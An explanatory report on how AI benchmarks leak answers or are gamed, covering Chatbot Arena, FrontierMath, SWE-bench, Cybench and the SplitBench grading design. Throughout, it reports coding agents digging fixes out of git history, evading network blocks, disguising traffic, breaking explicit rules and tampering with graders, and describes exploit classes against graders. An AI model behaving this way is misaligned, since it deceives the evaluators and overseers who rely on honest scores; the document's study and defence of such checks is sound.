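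"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Chatbot Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models account for 40.9% of the data, but this is close to the paper's combined figure of 38.6% for the two groups. Arena's operators also selected some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

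Old questions show a developer part of a future test, because visitors repeat them. Among 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere received from the site, about a fifth of the questions were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. In January 2025, visitors repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 questions word for word.

To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

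| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, while MMLU scores declined slightly. The paper interprets this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as judge, so the figure doesn't directly measure votes on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that agreement could weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The lack of improvement on MMLU is also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can become much better at answering open questions without learning more facts. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on a test drawn from the same source,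 even with little tuning.

### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to all the problem statements and to all the solutions except those for a holdout of 50 problems, which Epoch had not yet completed.
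- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.
- Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many of them did not know.

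The statement does not restrict how OpenAI may use the problems. In online discussions at the time, people at Epoch referred to a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, and OpenAI said it had not used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders could not check either assurance. The second is broader because it also rules out using scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model.

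After the disclosure, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. OpenAI kept its access, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the June 2026 edition, still lists OpenAI's exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

The economist Paul Romer considered the holdout inadequate. He points out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would also own and see the statements of those 50 problems, so Epoch could not use them to test o3 on problems nobody at OpenAI had seen. Like a Kaggle entrant, OpenAI would have the questions but not the answers. However, Epoch estimates that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest several days, so a large company could afford to have all 50 solved.

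The 50 holdout problems still allow a useful check, because a model that had benefited from the solutions to the other 250 should do worse on the holdout if the two sets are equally hard. But this check can detect only a large advantage. If a model's true success rate is 30% on both sets, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more would be clear evidence.

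OpenAI's published results for o3 did not settle the matter. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran those tests without Epoch's involvement. Epoch lists several possible reasons why its own results differed, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power, better supporting software, or a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's set and 290 in Epoch's). Any of these could explain a difference in scores even if OpenAI did not misuse its access.

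### The dispute over secret tests

Keeping a test secret prevents a developer from training on the answers, but the test can still leak because each run sends the problems to whoever operates the model. Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks instead of the developer's own service, for data security.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch released an edition that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 others, 42% of the set in total. For a year and a half, developers and journalists had quoted scores from a test whose errors they could not see. Even a few errors can affect a ranking. The private part of Tier 4, the hardest section, had only 48 problems,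 so each was worth about two percentage points.

Errors in a public test can still go unnoticed for months. Epoch had published a dozen problems as examples, and in January 2026 it corrected the statement of one that had been public since February 2025. By then, several models had correctly answered the problem as misstated. Public coding tests such as SWE-bench have had serious defects too. But anyone who doubts a result on a public test can examine the question, the expected answer and the scoring, whereas readers of a secret test's results have to trust its custodian.

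Readers can't rerun a private test, so the independence of the organisation that keeps it is decisive. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls any organisation that hides part of its evaluation a private evaluator, which includes Chatbot Arena and the leaderboards of the data company Scale AI. Such organisations often depend on the companies they assess. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 on it and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed the xAI payment, so readers can take it into account, and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would have published any result.

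Some tests need no secret answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch includes a problem only if a computer can verify a proposed solution. There are no known solutions to leak, and outsiders can inspect both the problem and the check. But this approach works only for questions whose answers are much easier to verify than to find, and a model that solves none of them scores zero whether it is close to solving one or far from it.

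### A simulated market for benchmarks

Secrecy may also change what a benchmark measures. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* by simulating a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, a regulator and the media. Each month for 40 months, the developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work. Language models make these decisions in one version of the simulation, and fixed rules determine them in another.

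Each developer has an ability level in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks independently). A benchmark's score is a weighted sum of these levels plus some noise. Customers' satisfaction is also a weighted sum of these levels, with weights that reflect their needs. The quantity of interest is the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it most closely matches.

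Dave and colleagues compared a market with only public benchmarks to one with only private holdouts. In the runs with language models, private holdouts reduced the gap on ten of thirteen benchmarks. They widened it in all ten runs on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the version with fixed rules, the gap changed in the same direction on twelve of the thirteen benchmarks.

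This happens because the private tests weight the six areas slightly differently from the public ones. For example, if a medical benchmark weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, a model with levels of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.8 in reasoning scores 0.605 (the levels and the second weight are invented for illustration). If the private version weights both areas equally, the same model scores 0.65, although it serves its users no better. In the simulation, developers had invested heavily in reasoning because most benchmarks rewarded it, so they got undeserved credit on a private medical test that shifted weight towards reasoning.

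Secrecy alone had no consistent effect. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs. In the version with fixed rules, over 90% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from developers investing differently. The experiment is therefore mainly about holdouts that differ from the public test, and it gives little evidence that secrecy makes developers build better models.

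A simulation like this lets an experimenter change one rule while holding the others fixed, which nobody can do in the real market. It can show that a mechanism follows from its assumptions, but not how often the mechanism occurs in practice. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves, and some of the results depend on such choices. When they measured the gap only for customers with a strong interest in safety, four of the thirteen benchmarks changed sides. They present their result as a hypothesis and have not tested whether any real benchmark's private questions reward a different mix of abilities from its public ones.

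## SWE-bench: answers that reach the model in training or during the test

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real software bugs. The bugs come from public projects whose developers had already fixed them, so the answers were online before the test existed. *Contamination* occurs when a model gets information about the answers by some means other than the ability being tested. With SWE-bench, this can happen during training or during the test.

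### From bug fixes to test questions

Open-source developers keep their code in a *repository*, which holds the current files and a history of earlier versions. On GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, users report a bug by opening an *issue*. A developer with a fix submits it as a *pull request*, often with tests that show it works. *UTBoost* (2025) describes how SWE-bench pairs 2,294 issues from 12 Python repositories with the changes that resolved them. Each pair becomes a task:

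1. The harness restores the repository to its state just before the fix.
2. The model receives this code and the text of the issue, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the files).
3. The harness applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others already passed and check that the patch has not broken anything else.

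The model gets credit only if every test passes. But the project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that also works may fail them. The developers' fix is the reference solution, and it remains in the project's public history.

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 professional developers review the tasks and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Some of these tasks were still flawed. Epoch AI found 85 that none of the five leading entries on the leaderboard could solve, and a closer look at 40 of them revealed problems with the tasks themselves.

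### Two benchmarks OpenAI stopped recommending

SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models, so developers had a reason to raise them. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, usually tests that demanded something the issue did not mention. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never gives, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately.

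OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found bad tests in 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

The flawed tests also exposed contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

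OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, in up to 15 turns per task, to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, quoted parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The results show that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

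OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from larger changes to software. Its public tasks come from 11 repositories. Scale AI withholds tasks from another 12 repositories and from 18 proprietary startup repositories. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes the benchmark as contamination-resistant and reports that leading models solved 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on Verified. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks reached 80.3%.

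In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. In one task, the instructions specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

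The agents judged 4.1% of all tasks to be broken because their tests checked too little, which makes them easier to pass. The remaining broken tasks, 23% of the total, had flaws that can make correct work fail. A model that failed all of those could score at most 77%, yet the best score was 80.3%. If the agents' labels are right, the leading model must have met some requirements that its instructions left out or contradicted. It may have guessed them, remembered them, or looked them up.

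Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a revision by Scale AI and Reflection AI. This is far more than OpenAI estimated, partly because 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading setup. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, they kept the hidden tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new text alone. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

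### Five routes to the answer

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by the remedies that fail to stop it. Their taxonomy has four routes through training and one that opens during the test:

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | Remedy it survives | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item | Gemini's recall of a SWE-bench fix | Deleting exact copies from the training data | Keeping the item out of training in any form |
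| Derivative | The material behind the item | Published case reports used to write a private genetics test | Withholding the test | Control over sources, or questions that need several sources combined |
| Temporal | The later outcome | A gene discovery that the model is supposed to predict | Control over sources | Questions still unresolved when training data ends |
| Distributional | The usual pattern of such items | New word problems in a familiar form | Writing new items after training | Altered versions of the items |
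| Acquired | The answer, during the run | A fix left in the repository's history | Every remedy aimed at training | Isolation and a review of transcripts |

Deleting exact copies of test items from the training data does not keep the answers out, because paraphrases get past filters that look for matching text. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model's performance to the level of GPT-4.

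Some cases fit more than one category. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` could count as derivative, because it came from public material about the project, or as temporal, because the task is set before the release described in that material. The classification matters for choosing a remedy, since keeping SWE-bench's own files out of the training data would not have removed Django's release notes.

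To check for distributional contamination, a tester can change the names and numbers in a problem without changing the reasoning it requires, and see whether the score drops. A benchmark can also generate new cases for each round. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) does this for 41 kinds of electrical engineering task. A program redraws the numbers in a public case from a secret random seed, and keeps the result only if a reference solver can still solve it. Outsiders can inspect the program without learning the hidden cases. However, developers can also use such a program to produce unlimited practice material. A good score then shows that the model can handle new numbers, but is little evidence that it can handle new kinds of problem.

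Angulo and colleagues divide acquired contamination into three levels: the answer is in the test environment, the model finds it on the web, or the model breaks through the isolation around the test, as happened in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. This contamination depends on the individual run, so a benchmark's creators can't guarantee that later scores are free of it. Whoever publishes a score has to report how they controlled for it.

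The paper's central claim, that a private test set closes only the direct route, is true if "private" means only that the items are unpublished. A secret task based on a public bug fix remains exposed, because a model can train on the repository or find the fix online. But many private tests also use private sources, such as Scale AI's proprietary repositories, which largely close the derivative route and leave little to find on the web. The open mathematics problems that Epoch AI collects have no known answers that could leak by any route. Secrecy does not reliably close even the direct route if a developer has privileged access, as OpenAI had to most of FrontierMath's solutions.

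The categories are also hard to apply. Two outside coders used them to record which safeguards were described in 41 evaluation documents, none of which covered all five routes. The coders' agreement on the study's eight variables ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For derivative and distributional contamination, the values were low mainly because the documents rarely mentioned any safeguard. For acquired contamination, the coders actually disagreed, often about whether the system could obtain an answer during the run.

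### The Poolside training run

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found acquired contamination while training its Laguna M.1 model with reinforcement learning. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by about 20 points over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking.

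The cause was the repository history in the test environment. Git, the program that keeps this history, stores each saved version as a *commit*. The harness had set the files back to the commit before the fix, but the later commits were still on the disk. In a task from the automation tool Ansible, the agent found the full fix in three commands. It searched all commit descriptions for `ensure_type`, the function it had to change, and then displayed a recent commit that matched the task.

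Poolside removed the later commits, but a review of transcripts showed agents looking for answers elsewhere. One tried to download Django's repository, with its history, from GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site, and package registries, which distribute software releases. Some of these attempts failed. The block also caused problems, because the harness needed GitHub to install software and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there.

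It is not always clear what counts as cheating. On a graphics task from another benchmark, an agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and used it for ideas without copying it. Programmers routinely do this, and Adams and colleagues regard it as an important skill.

They do not explain how the model came to search for fixes so often, and they give no corrected score. But reinforcement learning would encourage the habit in any environment with the same leak, because a copied fix earns the same reward as an original one. *Maco-RL* (2026) documents this for another group's models, which retrieved fixes from repository history both in training tasks and on SWE-bench Verified. The models also copied code from leftover build files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also lists searches of repository history among the shortcuts that coding agents take. A model trained on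 tasks that leak answers can therefore learn to look for them, which raises its score if the test leaks answers too.

### What isolation does to the scores

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the effect of such lookups for Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor reviewed 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without access to the pass/fail results. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as ones where the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web. Jain then repeated the test with the repository history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

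Successes with a retrieved fix made up about 55 points of Opus 4.8's score, but isolation lowered the score by only 14 points. If isolation affected only those tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of them without the lookup. Dan and colleagues report a similar result for a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). A pass with a retrieved answer is therefore not evidence that the model can solve the task itself, but the model may still be able to.

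Test harnesses differ in how strictly they isolate agents. Jain's harness lets agents reach package registries, which may carry later releases of the project with the bug fixed. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety blocks GitHub and moves the repository history to a hidden path during the test. An agent that searched the disk thoroughly might still find the history, and the Center warns that its safeguards may be incomplete. Dan and colleagues remove the bug fix from the history and allow a connection only to the service that runs the model. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a download request as traffic to that service, but the request was still blocked. Dan and colleagues also grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, because agents can tamper with the grader in the original one.

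### Telling models not to look

Blocking access takes engineering work and may remove tools that an agent needs. Writing an instruction takes much less work. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested how well instructions work in *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode. They used 22 models and 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system or a code to find a secret string, the flag. The tasks came from past competitions, with published solutions online, and the agents could search the web.

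Each model attempted every task under three conditions. The first prompt said nothing about cheating. The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or its solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. This produced 1,518 traces, or records of what the agents did. A language model judged every trace, a program searched for suspicious commands the judge had missed, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues excluded 23 traces from one model, which had mostly stopped without attempting the tasks, and reported these results for the rest:

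| Instruction | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes involving cheating | Tasks passed | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The paper calls the first column *cheat propensity*. It includes failed attempts, which is one reason the figures are so much higher than in earlier audits of Cybench. Those audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. "Cheating" is a strong word for the first condition, in which the models had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. But a looked-up flag is not evidence of hacking ability, whether or not the search was forbidden.

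Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline's last two columns to cheating. This probably overstates the inflation because, as on SWE-bench Pro, a model may cheat on tasks it could have solved. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, only eight of them without cheating. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all without cheating, so it could evidently have solved many of the tasks it looked up. Across all models, the share passed without cheating was about 35% under either warning, which suggests that cheating had inflated the baseline score by six or seven points. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of up to four tasks for a single model may be due to chance.

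Under the severe prompt, eight models still had passes that involved cheating. Tasks with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but those with attempts to find the flag in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. The rise is small and could be noise, although seven models tried this only after receiving the severe warning. In seven cases under that prompt, a model mentioned the rule and then broke it. Poolside similarly found that an instruction not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour in an early test but did not stop it.

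Instructions can separate permitted from forbidden uses of the same tool, which isolation can't do. An agent may need the web to read documentation, and a clear rule allows this while forbidding a search for the solution. The rule also gives reviewers a standard for judging transcripts. Adams and colleagues value this because a developer can then fairly penalise a model that was given the rule and broke it.

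But an instruction can't replace enforced isolation as evidence that a score is clean. Angulo and colleagues do not accept instructions as a control, because a test's validity should not depend on whether the system being tested obeys. Trashchenkov argues for the same reason that isolation must be "structural rather than instructional". Models also differ in how often they obey, so a ranking based on raw passes would partly reward those that ignored the rule. Under the severe prompt, Grok 4.20 still tried to cheat on 43.5% of tasks, while Opus 4.8 never did.

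Instructions and isolation can't remove an answer that a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this about their revised benchmark, whose bug fixes were public before any of the tested models existed. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks with the network closed. It can't have downloaded the fixes during the test, but it may remember some of them from training.

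## SplitBench: keeping the answers away from the code being graded

To grade a coding agent, a harness usually has to run the agent's code, which may let the code influence its own grade. The code could change the tests, read the expected answers, or falsely report success. Blocking web access and deleting a repository's later history stop agents from looking up answers on SWE-bench, but they don't prevent this interference because it happens during grading, after the agent has finished.

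*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) proposes SplitBench, a framework that runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another. The judging side holds the expected answers and never runs the agent's code. This design applies *privilege separation*, the computer security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not control the rest.

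### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

Two audits by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how widespread the problem is. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the earlier one, an April 2026 audit of eight prominent agent benchmarks. The team's exploit agent solved no tasks, yet it scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants), and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

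A month later, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten benchmarks, including OSWorld but not GAIA, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They used an automated tool called BenchJack, which works out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches for flaws, and builds an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks but stayed below 90% on AgentBench, a collection of quite different tasks.

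BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which Wang, Li and colleagues sort into eight classes. In three, the agent has too much access, because it shares an environment with the grader, can reach the answers, or has permissions it doesn't need. Two concern misplaced trust, where the grader executes something the agent supplied or accepts a result that the agent's code could have altered. The other three are weaknesses in scoring, where the grader matches text too loosely, checks the wrong condition, or relies on a judge model that follows instructions hidden in an answer. Shared environments and misplaced trust in results did the most damage because they let one exploit work on nearly every task.

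The audits measured what an exploit could achieve, not how often models cheat. A model that doesn't try to cheat can still get a meaningful score on a vulnerable benchmark, but the score alone doesn't show whether the model cheated.

Repairing the flaws one at a time had limited success. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch the benchmarks and then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four patches reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, remained highly exploitable. On four benchmarks with sounder designs, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share to below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-navigation test WebArena. Zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The patches were written in response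 to its attacks, so a different attacker might still succeed.

Moving the grader to its own environment helps, but may not be enough. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a workflow that does this, then alternates between a model that looks for exploits in the grader's source code and one that repairs them. It checks that legitimate solutions still pass before accepting a repair. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the strongest attacker with access to the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks. They point out that the verdict still came from the environment where the agent's code was running.

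### One task, step by step

Houlamy and colleagues explain their design with a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering jobs. The agent has to extend ABS, a small scripting language, so that programmers can take every second or third item of a text or list. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should return `"ace"`. SplitBench grades the task as follows:

1. The agent changes the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, in an environment that contains only public task material. It can try out its own examples, but they don't count towards the verdict.
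2. When the agent has stopped, SplitBench collects the files it changed, but only from the directories meant for its work. It leaves out the test files and anything the agent compiled. The remaining files are the *candidate*.
3. SplitBench copies the candidate into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the modified interpreter there.
4. A trusted component called the *Oracle* sends in a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected results.
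5. A small program called the *adapter* runs the interpreter on each expression and returns whatever comes out, such as `"ace"` or an error message. It doesn't judge the output.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and size.
7. The Oracle compares each value with the expected one and decides whether the candidate passes.

In the original benchmark, the expression, the expected `"ace"` and the comparison are all in one test file, which runs alongside the agent's code. Code that takes over this test program can report a pass without producing `"ace"`. Under SplitBench, taking over the adapter is not enough to fake a pass, because the Oracle ignores claims of success and checks only the values.

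Some tasks don't require running the agent's code. When the task is to find the best move in a chess position, the Oracle only reads the agent's answer file.

SplitBench also runs each test, or group of related tests, in a fresh environment. For example, one Terminal-Bench task requires a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the Python version and then the C version in the same environment, so the Python run can tamper with the C program before it runs. Separate environments prevent this.

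### What crosses the boundary

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agent | Public instructions and files |
| Agent | Test environment | Changed files from the permitted directories |
| Oracle | Test environment | Test inputs without expected results |
| Test environment | Oracle | Outputs in a fixed format |
| Oracle | Operator | The verdict |
| Oracle | Agent | Nothing |

The agent's code receives the test inputs but can't send them back to the agent, because the test environment has no network connection and SplitBench destroys it after each case. If this works as designed, replacing the expected answers would not change what the agent observes, which is the condition for noninterference.

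The outputs are the riskiest data to cross the boundary, because they come from an environment that the agent's code may control. During development, a reviewer found an Oracle that used a number in the candidate's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits how much memory each Oracle can use. It also counts a crash, a timeout or badly formed output as a failed test.

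Only two things have to stay secret. One is the *hidden data*, meaning the expected answers and any unpublished test inputs. The other is a random seed that the operator chooses for each run. Some tests use random inputs, and an agent that knew the seed could work them out in advance.

The grading code can be public because it contains the rule for comparing answers but not the answers. An agent may know that the Oracle will compare its third output with a stored value, but it still has to produce that value. Similarly, a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the key is secret. Publishing the code also lets outsiders look for mistakes in the grading.

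The rule against trusting reported results has an exception. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that existing features still work. Rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work, so for 87 of the 112 converted tasks, SplitBench accepts the original test program's report of these tests. A candidate could forge that report to hide damage to existing features, but it could not pass by forgery alone, because the Oracle still checks the values from tests of the new feature.

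### Converting existing benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. One AI agent rewrote each task's grading but kept the original tests, and another looked for ways to break the result. The reviewing agent found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions that the team eventually kept, including security problems in 67. At public prices, the two agents cost a median of about $10 per task.

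| | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 89 | 113 | 202 |
| Converted | 68 | 112 | 180 |

To check that the conversions graded fairly, the team had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol attempt the tasks, then ran both SplitBench and the benchmark's own (*native*) grader on the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the native grader had counted crashed tests as passed. In 12, the agent had changed or added test files, which only the native grader used. The remaining one involved a program whose results depended on timing.

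The comparison leaves out five tasks whose native tests depend on something that copying the files can't preserve, such as a running server. It also omits seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade because of an error in two conversions. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, the agreement would be 98.2%. SplitBench therefore rarely changes the verdict on ordinary work, but the verdicts could still be wrong, because both graders use the same tests and would share any mistakes in them.

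The team also prepared 429 attacks that tampered with the grading. The native graders accepted 230 of them (54%), and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is less informative than it looks, because the team admitted a conversion only if it rejected all the attacks prepared for it. A fair assessment therefore needed attacks that had not been used to select the conversions.

### New attacks and weak tests

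For the new attacks, Houlamy and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 to obtain a pass without solving the task. It made one attempt at each task with only a description of SplitBench, and another with the task's grading code as well. It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. The others ended as follows:

| Result | Description only | With the grading code |
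|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because of weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed because of a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

Most of the passes came from tests that accept bad work. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only whether the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote down every number below ten million. In another, the agent has to provide a way to save a geographic index as data that a program can load later. The test saves and loads the index within a single run, so the attacker saved only a reference to the original, which was still in memory.

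SplitBench keeps the original tests, so it can't reject such work. It can establish that the candidate's files produced the outputs the tests require, but not that those outputs prove the task is done. When given the 47 passes based on weak tests, the native graders accepted 40 and rejected seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

The grading code seems to have helped the attacker mainly by revealing what the tests failed to check. With the code, passes that relied on weak tests rose from 14 to 33, although more attempts also ran to completion. Weak tests let an attack through on 29 of the 68 converted tasks in Terminal-Bench, compared with 5 of 112 in DeepSWE. These are minimum figures, since the attacker had at most two attempts per task.

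Tests can be too weak even when no one is attacking them. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini on TAU-bench, another agent benchmark.

The three faked implementations show a related limit, which is that the Oracle can't detect how a candidate computed a value. One task asked for new statistical functions in a software library. The candidate passed the calls to a different library that already had the functions, so the Oracle received correct values. A person or a monitoring program could find such tricks in the record of the agent's work. But Houlamy and colleagues advise against letting a monitor change the verdict automatically, because the agent writes part of that record and could mislead the monitor.

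The conversion errors were simple oversights. In the chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code contained the expected answer, and the attacker read it. The reviewing agent had missed the comment. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion if nobody runs a campaign of attacks like theirs.

No attack succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the attacker had instructions not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls. The team reviewed both separately. All the attempts came from one model, and 307 are too few to rule out a rare flaw. If each attempt had a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding through such a flaw, the chance of seeing no successes in 307 attempts would still be more than a third.

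A smaller set of attacks on the native graders suggests that the separation helps. The model's safeguards interrupted most of the attempts, but 71 of the 96 that finished passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files. But these attacks were aimed at the native graders, so they would probably work less well against any other grader.

### Which kind of isolation helps most

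SplitBench combines several protections, so its results don't show how much each contributes. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of each of six common protections. They collected 456 agent runs from three benchmarks, in which annotators identified 419 episodes of reward hacking, some of them deliberately provoked by researchers. For each episode, they determined whether each protection alone would have made it impossible.

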